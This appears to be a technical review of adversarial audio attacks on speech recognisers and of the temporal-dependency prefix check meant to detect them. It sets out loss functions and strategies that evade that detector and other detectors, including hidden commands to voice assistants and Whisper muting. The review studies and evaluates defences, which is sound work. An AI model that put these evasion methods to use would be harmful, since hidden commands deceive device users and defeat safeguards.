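L(x′) = L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′_pre), t_pre)

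Here x′ is the altered clip, x′_pre is its first part, f(·) is the recogniser's transcript, and t is the target phrase. L is the loss between the recogniser's output and a text. There is no term for loudness because the shrinking limit controls it.

The remaining choice is t_pre, the text that the prefix should produce. In the conference version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues call the way they calculate it their most important change. They count the characters in the prefix's current transcript, then take the same number of characters from the start of the target phrase:

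t_pre = the first l characters of t, where l = len(f(x′_pre))

In one example, the attack uses the clip about the rats, and the target is "hey google please cancel my medical appointment". Before the attack starts, DeepSpeech transcribes the first half of the clip as "then good bye said the raps", which has 27 characters including spaces. For the first step, t_pre is therefore the first 27 characters of the target, "hey google please cancel my".

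Suppose the first half yields "he goes cancer" some steps later, as it did after the ordinary attack. That transcript has 14 characters, so t_pre is now "hey google ple". If the optimiser can turn "he goes cancer" into "hey google ple" while the whole clip still yields the full command, the clip passes the check.

The attacker already knows what the whole clip's final transcript must be, so the target for the prefix can be taken from t. If the attack instead copied the detector and used the first l characters of the whole clip's current transcript, the two losses would conflict. At the first step, those characters are "then good bye said the rats", so the loss for the prefix would pull the first half of the audio towards the original sentence, while the loss for the whole clip pulled the same samples towards "hey google". The conflict would last until the whole clip's transcript changed.

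An attacker could also fix t_pre in advance, as half of the target phrase for a cut at one half, but this would make the attack harder for no benefit. Half of this phrase is "hey google please cance", which has 23 characters. Because the check trims the longer transcript, 14 matching characters are as good as 23, and aiming for 23 would mean fitting nine more into the same two seconds. When l follows the recogniser's output, the phrase can fall wherever it takes the least noise.

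Yang and colleagues call this text t_k but don't define it. In an example of their concatenation attack, they used the fixed text "this is an" as the first part's target, so they may have used a fixed text in the combination attack too.

A low enough value of the new loss guarantees that the attack succeeds, at least against a decoder that finds the most probable text. CTC loss is −ln P, where P is the probability of the desired text, so it is never negative. If the sum of the two losses is below ln 2, or about 0.69, each loss is too, and each desired text has a probability above one half. No other text can be more probable, so the decoder must output t for the whole clip and t_pre for the prefix. These agree, so the clip passes the check. Tramèr and colleagues found that many failed evaluations used a loss without this property, so even minimising it perfectly might not have produced a successful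 attack.

### Three cuts in place of a random one

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the hardest version of the check, which cuts each clip at a random point between 0.2 and 0.8 of its length. They required each adversarial clip to pass at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, hoping it would also pass at the cuts in between, and they report that it did.

The placement of these three cuts helps because every cut in the defender's range is within 0.125 of the clip length from one of them, or half a second in a four-second clip. The average distance is under 0.06. With Yang and colleagues' five cuts, a draw of 0.2 was 0.3 away from the nearest. Using three cuts also takes less computation. Their prefixes add up to one and a half clip lengths, so each step should take about two and a half times as long as in the ordinary attack, compared with four and a half times for the five cuts.

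The success at cuts between the prepared ones is compatible with the earlier finding that a clip prepared for 2/3 gained nothing at 3/4, because the unprepared fixed cuts that Yang and colleagues tested were all to one side of the prepared ones. A clip whose opening words survive cuts at both 0.5 and 0.75 will probably survive one at 0.6, but nothing in the objective protects it beyond the last prepared cut. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since Tramèr and colleagues give no figures for the cuts in between.

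### What an exact match does to the detector

If the prefix's transcript exactly matches the start of the whole clip's transcript, the character error rate is 0, the lowest possible score. Any threshold strict enough to flag that clip would flag every clip, including all ordinary speech.

In fact the altered clips look better than natural ones. The benign clip about the rats scores 1/22 because of "raps", while a successful attack on it scores 0. When every altered clip scores 0, it can tie with a benign clip but never outscore one, so

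AUC = ½ × (share of benign clips that score 0)

If 40% of benign clips matched perfectly, the AUC would be 0.20, far below chance. An attack that completely succeeds by character error rate can't leave an AUC above 0.5. The original attack never fully worked by that measure, since the lowest AUC that Yang and colleagues reported for it was 0.518.

"Hey google ple" matches the first 14 characters of the target, but its word error rate is 1/3 because its third word is not "please". Tramèr and colleagues tested only the character score. Switching to the word score would help an operator little, because ordinary speech also gets cut mid-word, and an attacker could round t_pre to whole words.

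### One decibel

Tramèr and colleagues therefore measured how much evading the check increased the size of the perturbation. Its median peak rose from 41 to 46, an increase of 12%, or 1 dB. For speech that peaks at a tenth of the 16-bit maximum, the perturbation would go from 38 dB below the speech to 37 dB below.

The search lowers its limit by 10%, or 0.9 dB, at a time. The check therefore set the typical attacker back by about one round of the search.

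On LibriSpeech, the defences that Yang and colleagues had borrowed from image recognition and rejected forced an adaptive attacker to make the perturbation between 10 and 25 dB louder. The temporal-consistency check they kept seems to have required a much smaller increase. The experiments used different clips and averages, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Even 1 dB may be an overestimate, because Tramèr and colleagues required a perfect match. An attacker doesn't need one, since a real detector has to tolerate small mismatches or it would flag the clip about the rats.

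### Why randomness did not help

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from this case that subtle differences in implementation can decide whether an attack works, and that defences "rarely benefit" from randomness added without a principled reason.

Choosing the cut at random gives little protection, because the defender has few distinct cuts to choose from. Yang and colleagues' released code converts the cut into a whole number of frames, at 50 frames per second. A four-second clip has 200 frames, of which about 120 fall between 0.2 and 0.8 of its length, so the defender has roughly 120 prefixes to choose from, and neighbouring ones are almost identical. An attacker could include all of them in the objective, but three cuts turned out to be enough. The prefixes average half a clip each, so including them all would mean processing about 61 clip lengths at every step, and an attack that took an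 hour in 2018 would have taken two and a half days.

Another of the thirteen defences, ME-Net, randomly discards pixels from an image and reconstructs the image from those that remain. An attack that did not account for this randomness left the classifier with 35% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random draws at each step, accuracy fell to 15%. In both defences, the randomness had mostly made testing harder.

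Choosing the cut at random can also help an attacker who gets more than one try. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds that random defences can be more vulnerable to repeated attempts, and that they often work just as well without the randomness. Suppose a badly made adversarial clip passes the prefix check at only 30% of cuts. If the defender draws a new cut each time, the clip has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of passing at least once in three tries, and a 97% chance in ten. With a fixed cut, a clip that fails once will fail every time. The operator could block anyone who sets off an alarm, but with false alarms as common as in later tests, that would lock out many ordinary users.

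### How solid is the result?

Even the full version of the account is only about two pages long, and it doesn't give the number of clips, the target phrases or the spread around the two medians, so some clips may have needed much more than 1 dB. It doesn't name the recogniser either, though it was presumably DeepSpeech, for which both the check and the original attack were written. The experiment doesn't show how much distortion the attack would need on a newer system, but the objective needs only a differentiable loss for each prefix, and other recognisers provide one.

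The length of the matching prefixes is also missing. If a quarter of the clip yields no text, l is 0 and the match is trivially exact, which could account for some successes at the earliest cut.

Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all their attacks, so anyone can rerun the one on the prefix check. NeurIPS published three reviewers' comments alongside the paper, and all three accepted its claims and methods as correct. One complained that the space limit had pushed the most interesting parts into the supplement. Another wanted a precise statement of what each attacker can access. For the prefix check, the attacker can access the recogniser's gradients, the detection method and the range of cuts. The attacker doesn't need the threshold, because a score of 0 is below any usable one.

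It is still unclear why the original attack failed when this one succeeded. The shared weight is largely ruled out as the cause. The remaining candidates are the choice of t_pre, the rule for lowering the limit, and the placement of the cuts, and the cause is probably some combination of them. Hussain and colleagues credit the success to an objective that includes several cuts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues had also included several.

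### Did the check's inventors reply?

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences and offered to share their adversarial examples. The inventors of twelve replied and confirmed that the evaluations were accurate. The paper doesn't identify the team that did not respond, so readers can't tell whether Yang and colleagues confirmed the evaluation of their defence.

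Yang and colleagues do not seem to have published a response. Their project page does not mention the later attack and repeats the original abstract, which describes the check as "resistant to adaptive attacks considered in our experiments".

Tramèr and colleagues allowed that some version of the idea behind each of these defences might still make a recogniser harder to attack, but they held that whoever proposes one has to show this with a strong adaptive test.

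## Can attackers pass the check without aiming at the prefix transcript?

Tramèr and colleagues beat the check by optimising the prefix's transcript directly. Five other attacks have weakened or got past the check using objectives that include neither a prefix nor a cut point. Two of them, both from 2020, were designed with the check in mind. The other three were designed for different goals, and their inventors ran the check afterwards.

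Cutting the audio at a random point gives little protection against attacks that don't target the prefix transcript, because they aren't designed around any particular cut. These attacks are also a test of the check's premise that adversarial audio inherently breaks temporal dependency. If that is true, clips made without regard to the prefix should nearly always fail the check.

### Making the recogniser rely less on later audio

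In Liu and Ditzler's explanation, the check works because cutting off the end of a clip removes information that DeepSpeech's backward LSTM would have carried back from it. They reasoned that a perturbation should survive the cut if it made this layer depend mostly on the current frame.

An LSTM layer keeps a running memory. At each frame it computes four quantities: how much old memory to keep, how much new content to store, how much to pass on, and the new content itself. Each combines a contribution from the current frame, W_z·x_t, with one from the layer's state at the neighbouring frame, U_z·h. In a backward layer, that neighbour is the next frame. The letter z indicates which of the four quantities the weights belong to. The attack adds this term to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

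Φ₂ = sum over z and t of ( ‖U_z h‖² − ‖W_z x_t‖² )

The first part of the term penalises the state's contribution, and the second rewards the current frame's contribution. If the state contributes 3 and the frame contributes 1, the term is 9 − 1 = 8. If the audio changes so that the state contributes 1 and the frame contributes 3, the term is 1 − 9 = −8. The weights W and U belong to the recogniser, so the attacker can shift this balance only by changing the audio.

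A constant α between 0 and 1 divides the effort between the two goals. With Φ₁ for the original Carlini–Wagner objective, Liu and Ditzler minimise

α · Φ₁/(Φ₁ + Φ₂) + (1 − α) · Φ₂/(Φ₁ + Φ₂)

A small α is meant to put more weight on suppressing the hidden states, but the formula can't be exactly what they ran. At α = 0.5 it equals ½ for any audio, so gradient descent can't improve it, yet they report working attacks at that value. Perhaps their code treated the denominator as a constant at each step. Anyone who wants to reproduce the attack has to resolve this discrepancy first.

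#### What it achieved

Liu and Ditzler attacked DeepSpeech with the 100 Common Voice clips that Carlini and Wagner released. With α = 0.1, the lowest value they tried, and the cut at one half, the check's AUC was 0.662 by WER and 0.622 by CER. For the ordinary attack, they quote Yang and colleagues' AUCs of 0.936 and 0.916. Those come from a separate experiment with 50 clips, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

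They describe the result as not much better than random guessing. With 100 clips of each kind, guessing would give an AUC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests, so the check kept some power to detect attacks.

One of their clips has the target "hello google please cancel my medical appointment", and its first half is transcribed as "helo google please cancel m". Under the released scoring rules, that gives a WER of 0.40 (2/5) and a CER of 0.09 (2/23). The ordinary attack's first half, "strage inlee", scores 1.00 and 0.82, and the harmless clip about the rats scores 0.17 and 0.05. The new clip's CER is therefore close to the harmless clip's, but its WER is still clearly higher. On average, CERs at small α were also close to those of benign speech, but WERs stayed at least 0.2 higher.

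At α = 0.1, the attack was less accurate than the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. Its full transcripts had a word error rate of 0.21 against the target phrase, or about one word in five wrong, compared with 0.13 in Liu and Ditzler's run of the ordinary attack. One of their printed examples ends in "exampl", which Carlini and Wagner would have counted as a failure. From α = 0.3 upwards, the attack was about as accurate as the ordinary one, but Liu and Ditzler give no AUCs for those settings.

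The perturbations were also louder, averaging 30 dB below the speech, compared with 45 dB below for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes their peak 5.6 times as high. This may overstate the difference, because Carlini and Wagner reported an average of −31 dB, and it isn't clear whether Liu and Ditzler measured the −45 dB on their own clips.

An attacker who can compute gradients has little reason to choose this method, since the direct attack gets the exact phrase for about 1 dB. The method is interesting mostly because it helps explain the mechanism. Liu and Ditzler changed how much the recogniser relied on later audio without targeting the prefix transcripts, and those transcripts still improved at most of the cuts they tried between 0.3 and 0.95.

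The improvement was incomplete, perhaps partly because the LSTM's memory passes directly from frame to frame, scaled by the forget gate, without going through the weights U. Even if every U_z·h were zero, the end of the clip could still influence earlier frames through the memory. Also penalizing the memory might have lowered the AUC more, but Liu and Ditzler didn't try it.

### Keeping the noise in proportion to the speech

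Zhang, Yan and colleagues took the original hypothesis at its word. If perturbations give themselves away by disturbing the shape of the waveform, an attacker should preserve the shape. Their attack, iterative proportional clipping, requires the perturbation δ at every sample i to satisfy

|δ_i| < B · |x_i|

where x is the original waveform and B is a constant, which they set to 0.2. A sample with the value 1,000 can move by up to 200, a sample with the value 10 by up to 2, and digital silence can't move at all. The attack repeats three steps.

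1. Compute the gradient of the usual objective (CTC loss plus a penalty on loudness) for every sample.
2. Treat that gradient as a raw perturbation, and clip it at each sample to the range the constraint allows.
3. Add the result to the audio and transcribe it. Stop if the transcript is the target phrase.

An attack usually took 3 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The constraint also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the hiss that the ordinary attack leaves in pauses. When 20 volunteers listened to two altered clips, 70% and 65% heard nothing abnormal, against 60% and 45% for Carlini–Wagner versions. The perturbations aren't necessarily quiet, though, because with B = 0.2 their peak can reach a fifth of the speech's peak, or −14 dB.

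The check's AUCs against the attack were:

| Cut | WER | CER | LCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.609 |
| 2/3 | 0.770 | 0.700 | 0.885 |
| 3/4 | 0.573 | 0.510 | 0.835 |
| 4/5 | 0.575 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| 5/6 | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.766 |

With a cut at 1/2, the check did no better than chance by WER or CER. Zhang, Yan and colleagues say that most of the AUCs lie between 0.5 and 0.7, which is true of nine of the fifteen. The other six are higher, and the AUC for LCP with a cut at 2/3 is above the 0.826 they list for the Carlini–Wagner attack. A defender who happened to use that setting would therefore have detected this attack no less well than the Carlini–Wagner attack.

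The AUC by WER rises from 0.524 to 0.770 and then falls to 0.573 as the cut moves from 1/2 to 3/4, which is odd because the attack doesn't use a cut. The paper doesn't explain these jumps or give the number of clips. A small sample seems the most likely cause.

#### The wrong comparison

A bigger problem is that these AUCs come from Wav2letter+, while those listed for the Carlini–Wagner attack come from DeepSpeech. Wav2letter+ has 17 convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones.

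A convolutional layer computes each output from a fixed window of neighbouring frames, so cutting the clip can change only the letter probabilities whose window extends past the cut. Wav2letter+, which is convolutional, is therefore closer than DeepSpeech to the limiting case in which every clip passes the check, whoever made it. In the printed examples, the first half of "transfer to bob ten dollars" yields exactly "transfer to bob", and the first half of "please delete the last transaction record" yields "please delete the last". A recogniser with short windows might also produce matching prefixes like these for the ordinary attack.

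The obvious control would be to run the Carlini–Wagner attack on Wav2letter+ and compute the check's AUC. The paper plots lower average error rates for its own clips than for Carlini–Wagner clips, but it doesn't name the recogniser used for the Carlini–Wagner clips.

Results from a variant of the attack suggest that success may depend on the recogniser. The variant perturbs only the loud first part of a recording and appends the quiet remainder unaltered. It worked on Wav2letter+, at least for the clips that the volunteers heard, while a similar attack that Yang and colleagues tried on DeepSpeech, the segment attack, succeeded on 2% of clips. The quiet remainder contains less speech to interfere with the attack, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recogniser either.

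### Removing sound instead of adding it

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* presents an attack for people who want to keep their phone calls out of automated surveillance. It splits a recording into its component frequencies with a Fourier transform, sets those weaker than a threshold to zero, and rebuilds the sound from the rest. Listeners barely notice the loss, but speech recognisers have apparently learned to depend on the missing components. The attacker finds the right threshold by raising it when the transcript is still correct and lowering it when the transcript is wrong, which takes at most 15 queries.

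For the test against the prefix check, the researchers altered whole recordings at a fixed strength "to maximally distort the temporal dependencies". They then sent Google's speech service 266 altered and 534 ordinary clips from TIMIT, a standard collection of read sentences, along with the first half of each clip.

The AUC by WER was 0.527. With that many clips, guessing would give between about 0.45 and 0.55, so this is the most precise null result among the five attacks. It also fits poorly with the hypothesis, because the researchers tried to damage temporal dependency as much as their method allowed, yet the detector meant to catch that damage showed no clear improvement over guessing.

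Google returned no text for either the whole recording or the first half of a fifth of the altered clips, and the AUC excludes these clips. Two empty transcripts agree perfectly, so including them would have made the check look worse. Excluding them was fair, though in practice an operator could treat an empty transcript of audible speech as suspicious in itself.

The researchers don't say how many of the remaining clips Google got wrong, and a clip that is still transcribed correctly will pass the check as an unaltered clip would. But failed attacks probably don't explain the result. Pizarro and colleagues later measured an average AUC of 0.78 for the same kind of attack on their own recognisers. For failed attacks to lower that to 0.527, about nine clips in ten would have had to keep their original transcripts, which is unlikely given that a fifth of them lost their text altogether. Google's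 recogniser may instead have revised its text less when it received the second half of each clip.

### Commands for recognisers the attacker can't see into

The Kenansville attack only garbles speech, and the check is known to be weak against attacks of that kind. The harder case for the hypothesis is a black-box attack that produces a chosen command. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) presents two such attacks, and the check gave opposite results for them.

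Occam needs only the transcripts that a commercial service returns. It works backwards compared with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attacker starts from a synthetic voice speaking the command, which the service already transcribes as desired, and moves the audio step by step towards an innocent recording. Each candidate counts only if the service still returns the command:

loss = distance to the innocent recording, if the transcript is the command; otherwise infinity

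Occam has no gradient to follow, so it makes random changes to groups of samples, keeps those that help, and bases its next changes on what has worked. After 30,000 queries (10,000 for Google), it had produced all ten target commands on each of five services. On average, the carrier had 27 times the power of the noise, a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.4 dB.

NI-Occam makes no queries to its target. The attacker uses gradients from Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, to write the acoustic features of a spoken command into a piece of music. The attacker first adds heavy random noise to the music, then reduces that noise by 0.2% per step, so that the original sound doesn't dominate early on. The attacker then plays the finished clip through a loudspeaker to a device they have never tested. The attack worked for 52% of commands across Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and an iFlytek app,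 with the music at about nine times the power of the noise.

For each attack, Zheng and colleagues compared 40 adversarial clips with 40 natural spoken commands. They cut each clip at a random point between 0.2 and 0.8 of its length and scored it by word error rate (WER). The AUC was 1.00 for Occam and 0.68 for NI-Occam. With so few clips, the NI-Occam AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.80, which is still well below Occam's.

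The perfect score for Occam, meaning that every natural command scored lower than every adversarial clip, is a little surprising. The commands Zheng and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper have two to five words, and a random cut through "play music" should often leave half a word.

#### A short stretch of altered audio

Zheng and colleagues attribute NI-Occam's result to the fact that its perturbation usually occupies only a small part of the recording, so splitting the audio doesn't disturb it.

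Suppose the hidden command takes up a fifth of a song. A random cut between 0.2 and 0.8 of the way through falls inside the command at most one time in three. If the cut falls after the command, the prefix contains the whole command and should yield the same text. If it falls before the command, the prefix is only music and may yield no text, in which case the check has nothing to compare. The explanation is plausible, but it describes a limitation of the check on long recordings with little speech, and has nothing to do with how natural the audio is. Zheng and colleagues also don't report how long the altered stretches were.

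The comparison set adds some doubt. NI-Occam hides its commands in music, so the natural comparison would be unaltered music, as it would have been in Yang and colleagues' test of CommanderSong. It is also unclear whether all 40 NI-Occam clips produced their commands, since four out of ten commands failed in the main experiment on Cortana, the assistant used to test countermeasures.

#### The same algorithm against a different model

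Zheng and colleagues also used Occam to attack speaker recognition, which outputs a person's identity instead of text. When they split those clips at a random point, the attack on Microsoft's speaker identification service still succeeded 80% of the time. They conclude that clips made to attack speaker recognition preserve temporal information as natural audio does, unlike clips made to attack speech recognition.

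But the same algorithm made both sets of clips, so the result is easier to explain by differences in the models and the kinds of answer they give than by differences in the audio. A voice's identity is much the same in either half of a recording, so a model that pools evidence over time can give the same answer for both. A transcript, however, depends on the order of the sounds and on what the recogniser infers from context.

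### A quiet voice inside a song

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the most complete success against the check, but also the least informative test of it, in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. Their ZQ-Attack also needs no queries. It starts by laying a quiet synthetic voice speaking the command over a song. A search then finds the position and the lowest volume at which four open-source recognisers all still output the command. Two of the four are convolutional and two use attention, so a perturbation that works on all of them can't depend much on the details of one design.

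The attack then refines the perturbation on each recogniser in turn, adding random noise at every step so that small changes to the audio are less likely to break the result. It also clips the perturbation at each sample in proportion to the song's loudness, much as Zhang, Yan and colleagues do. The finished recordings produced all ten commands on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. On average, the song had about 155 times the power of the perturbation (21.9 dB).

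Fang and colleagues report that the attack still succeeded for all ten commands on every service with the prefix check in place and cuts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They give no AUC, threshold or false-alarm rate. A check with a lax enough threshold lets everything through, so their figures can't be compared with an AUC of, say, 0.68. They also count successes leniently, because a command counts if at least one of its clips works, and they had five songs to hide each command in. At a cut of 0.2, the prefix of a song may contain no words, so passing the check there means little.

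Still, these clips probably would not fail the check often. A real voice reading the command would pass wherever the audio was cut, and ZQ-Attack starts from quiet audio of the spoken command. Over loudspeakers, listeners reported background speech in 15% of cases and recognised 4% of the commands after hearing the clip twice. With noise-cancelling headphones, those figures rose to 46% and 23%. If the clip does contain a faint voice speaking the command, the recogniser can transcribe something close to natural speech, whether it receives the whole song or only part of it.

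### Clips that barely work and clips with room to spare

Occam also starts from a synthetic voice, so starting from speech isn't enough to pass the check. The difference may come from how the attacks finish. Occam keeps moving its clip towards the innocent recording for as long as the service returns the command, so the final clip only barely works. NI-Occam and ZQ-Attack can't query their targets, so their clips need some margin to work on a recogniser they haven't been tested on.

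Both papers tested their clips against two other disturbances. One replaces each sample with the average of itself and its neighbours, and the other lowers the sampling rate to 12 kHz and then restores it. The table shows the number of successful attacks. For ZQ-Attack, this is the total across its four services.

| Attack | Undisturbed | After smoothing | After resampling | Prefix check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
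| Occam | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | AUC 1.00 |
| NI-Occam | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AUC 0.68 |
| ZQ-Attack | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 | all commands passed |

Occam does worst and ZQ-Attack does best in each of the last three columns. Clips that survive smoothing and resampling also tend to survive the loss of their ending, although smoothing and resampling have nothing to do with temporal dependency. Three attacks are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways. But we would expect this pattern if the check mainly catches perturbations with no margin and removing the end of a clip is just another disturbance.

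AudioShield, the privacy tool in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, fits the pattern. That 2025 paper appears to be the most recent to test the prefix check against a new attack. AudioShield prepares a single perturbation before the user speaks, so it can't tune the perturbation to how a sentence will end. It adds the perturbation to an encoded version of the user's speech and decodes the result back into sound. After smoothing, Google's service still failed on about 90% of the clips. With a prefix of one half, the check's AUC was the 0.74 already mentioned, though it would probably have been low anyway because AudioShield only garbles speech.

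### Does adversarial audio as such break temporal dependency?

These results make the general claim hard to defend. NI-Occam and ZQ-Attack produce chosen commands without aiming at the prefix transcript. The check detects NI-Occam poorly and apparently misses ZQ-Attack. The Kenansville attack damages the whole signal and leaves no trace that the check can find.

It is circular to defend the hypothesis by saying that the successful attacks are exactly those that preserve temporal dependency, unless temporal dependency can be measured without running the check. Zhang, Yan and colleagues say that their own clips preserve it, and Zheng and colleagues say much the same about NI-Occam.

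The only independent measure available is the correlation between the altered waveform and the original, and the detection results are the opposite of what it would predict. If the noise is unrelated to the carrier, the average noise levels imply a correlation of about 0.95 for NI-Occam on Cortana and about 0.99 for Occam on Alibaba's service, where Zheng and colleagues tested the countermeasures. By that measure, Occam's clips preserve the original better, yet the check caught all of them and did far worse on NI-Occam's.

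Proportional clipping may help attacks evade the check, since both attacks that use it did well. But one of them targeted a recogniser with limited access to later audio, and the other started from a real command and built in a margin. NI-Occam limits its perturbation to the same fixed range at every sample, loud or quiet, and still lowered the AUC to 0.68.

The check is still good at catching a narrower range of perturbations: those an attacker has reduced until they only just work on one recogniser given the whole clip. The Carlini–Wagner attack and Occam both produce such perturbations, by quite different methods, and the check catches both.

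A simple test of that claim would be to run the check on Carlini and Wagner's noise-resistant and MP3-resistant clips. They made these clips before the check existed, without optimising any prefix, and the perturbations are louder than in their ordinary clips. The check should miss many of them if it catches ordinary attacks because they lack margin, but should catch them more easily if perturbations inherently break temporal dependency. Neither Yang and colleagues nor any of the teams behind these later attacks report trying this.

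## Would a different comparison or a newer recogniser restore the check?

*FIRM* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the prefix check on Lingvo, a Google recogniser. The check had an AUC of 0.99 against an attack that hides its noise from human listeners, but 0.58 against a version of the attack optimised to survive simulated room echo. Neither version took the check into account, so the second version's added robustness is the most likely reason for the drop.

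They also repeated the original experiment on DeepSpeech, with 1,000 altered clips and ten target phrases, and got an AUC of 0.70 instead of 0.94. They attribute the difference to the original test using only 50 clips and three phrases. Sampling error alone can't explain a difference that large, because the original figure had a standard error of only about 0.026. The choice of phrases or some detail of the set-up must affect the result a good deal.

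Changing the recogniser therefore doesn't reliably help, even against attackers who ignore the check. A defender could also change what the check compares.

### Comparing both halves

Tramèr and colleagues end their account of the check with an exercise for the reader, which asks whether a different comparison would be an effective defence. The defender would cut the clip in two, transcribe each half separately, and test whether the two transcripts, joined in order, match the transcript of the whole clip. They give no answer, and nobody seems to have published one. Some readers thought this was the original method. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), for example, describes Yang and colleagues' check as splicing the transcripts of two sections and comparing the result with the transcript of the whole.

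Exact equality would be too strict, since it would flag the harmless clip about the rats over the word "raps". With a threshold, though, the two-halves check has advantages. It needs no trimming, because both texts should cover the whole sentence, and unlike the prefix check, it constrains the audio after the cut.

The gain is larger on recognisers that use no later audio, where every clip passes the prefix check. The left half still matches automatically, but the recogniser now starts the right half without the state it had built up over the left. An attack optimised for the whole clip may well depend on that state. Yang and colleagues' failed concatenation attack suggests that it does, since its second part worked alone but stopped working after the join.

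An attacker who knows the cut would minimise

‖δ‖² + c · [loss(x′, t) + loss(x′_L, t_L) + loss(x′_R, t_R)]

where x′ is the altered clip, x′_L and x′_R are its halves, and t_L followed by t_R spells the target t. The concatenation attack had the last two losses without the first. The combination attack had the first two without the third. Nobody has reported trying all three together, but they don't obviously conflict, because each half has to yield the same letters alone as it does within the whole. Tramèr and colleagues satisfied four such conditions (the whole clip and three prefixes) for about 1 dB. The right half might cost more than another prefix would, but it's hard to see why it would cost a lot.

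Short commands may allow an easier way to evade the check, even if the defender cuts the clip at a random point between 0.2 and 0.8 of its length. The attacker could finish the command before the earliest possible cut and make everything after it transcribe as silence. In a four-second clip, the first fifth has 40 of DeepSpeech's frames, and "hey google" needs only 11 (ten characters, counting the space, and a blank between the two o's). Wherever the cut fell, the part before it would transcribe as the full command and the part after it as nothing. This attack is also untested, but Carlini and Wagner found silence the easiest target.

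### Many short segments

With n segments, the attacker's problem becomes

minimise ‖δ‖² + c₀ · loss(x′, t) + c₁ · loss(s₁(x′), t₁) + … + c_n · loss(s_n(x′), t_n)

Here s_j(x′) is the j-th segment and t_j is the text it should yield. If the segments don't overlap, t₁ to t_n must join to form t, and using more segments doesn't make each step slower because their total length is still one clip. If the segments are nested prefixes, this is the attack that beat the original check.

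With extra cuts, the noise that produces a word has to sit in the same segment as the word, so the attacker can't spread it over the whole recording. But each extra cut can also damage a word of ordinary speech. If a cut spoils one word on average, a ten-word sentence cut into four pieces scores about 0.3 even without an attack.

No detector of this kind seems to have been published. *Chunking Defense for Adversarial Attacks on ASR* (Shao, Villalba and colleagues, 2022) describes the nearest experiment, a defence that processes a clip in chunks to try to break the attack. It was tested on 100 LibriSpeech clips with a recogniser trained on whole utterances, and the chunked transcripts weren't compared with those of the whole clips. The reported error rates still put limits on how such a comparison would have done. If the whole-clip transcript is 5% wrong and the chunked one is 12% wrong, the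 two must differ by 7% to 17% of the words. The same calculation works for altered clips, with the attacker's target as the reference.

| Chunk length | Errors on ordinary speech | Implied disagreement, ordinary speech | Errors against the attacker's target | Implied disagreement, altered clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clip | 4.9% | | 42% | |
| 6 s | 8.0% | 3–13% | 70% | at least 28% |
| 4 s | 10.2% | 5–15% | 69% | at least 27% |
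| 3 s | 12.4% | 8–17% | 77% | at least 35% |
| 2 s | 28.9% | 24–34% | 87% | at least 44% |

So a many-segment check would probably detect some attacks by attackers who ignore it. Its practical lower limit on this recogniser would be somewhere between two and three seconds, where disagreement on ordinary speech jumps. This is awkward because the clips in the original tests averaged about four seconds.

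These are averages, so individual clips could still overlap. The attack was also weak, with 42% of the target words wrong even on the undefended recogniser. Shao and colleagues rejoined the chunks before decoding, which probably repaired some words that would stay damaged if a detector decoded each chunk separately.

A defender could reduce the damage by cutting the audio only at pauses, but a four-second command may not have any, and an attacker can find the pauses just as easily.

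### Changing the sound and keeping the clip whole

Most of these problems come from discarding audio. In *Defending and Detecting Audio Adversarial Example using Frame Offsets*, Gong, Yan and colleagues (2021) instead add a few milliseconds of silence at the start and compare the transcripts before and after. The silence shifts the frame boundaries, and Dörr and colleagues had already found that such a shift was enough to disrupt the Carlini–Wagner clips they tested. Silence lasting half a frame step works best, while a full step has almost no effect.

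On DeepSpeech, the method's AUCs were close to 1 on all three collections and higher than the prefix check's in the same experiment, which used a single target phrase. The method cuts no words, so it should also suit one-word commands, and it doesn't depend on the recogniser using later audio.

Gong and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the offset can add enough silence to bring the total shift to a full frame step. They therefore tried random offsets between a quarter and three quarters of a step, and the defence still worked. But they didn't try an attacker who optimises over many offsets. DeepSpeech's step is 320 samples, so that range holds only about 160 offsets, and an attacker probably wouldn't need all of them.

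FIRM passes the clip through a filter whose coefficients change at random from sample to sample, then compares transcripts. Against the echo-resistant attack, FIRM's AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.58 for the prefix check. Adaptive attacks cut FIRM's AUC to between 0.62 and 0.76 when the filter was fixed, but it stayed at 0.96 or above when the filter was random. These results are better than the prefix check's, but they come from FIRM's inventors, who twice report an AUC of 1.00 after an adaptive attack, which a badly tuned attack would also produce.

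### Attacks that leave nothing to compare

All of these comparisons need text to compare, and Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a way to remove it in *Muting Whisper*. Whisper stops transcribing when it produces an end-of-text token. They optimised a 0.64-second sound, limited to 2% of full amplitude, so that Whisper produces this token first when the sound comes before speech. The same sound works for any recording, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the speaker will say.

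Across eight Whisper models, the sound silenced between 97.8% and 99.7% of LibriSpeech clips that were not used to make it. On three other collections, it silenced at least 92%. It failed mostly on long recordings. Random noise of the same length had no effect.

Raina and colleagues didn't test any detectors, but the prefix check would almost certainly miss this attack. The prefix begins with the same sound, so its transcript should also be empty and match the full clip's. Even a prefix that is only the first fifth of the clip contains the whole sound if the clip lasts at least 3.2 seconds. The word error rate calculation in the released code would then divide zero by zero. Depending on the software, the program either stops with an error or returns "not a number", which isn't above any threshold, so the clip passes.

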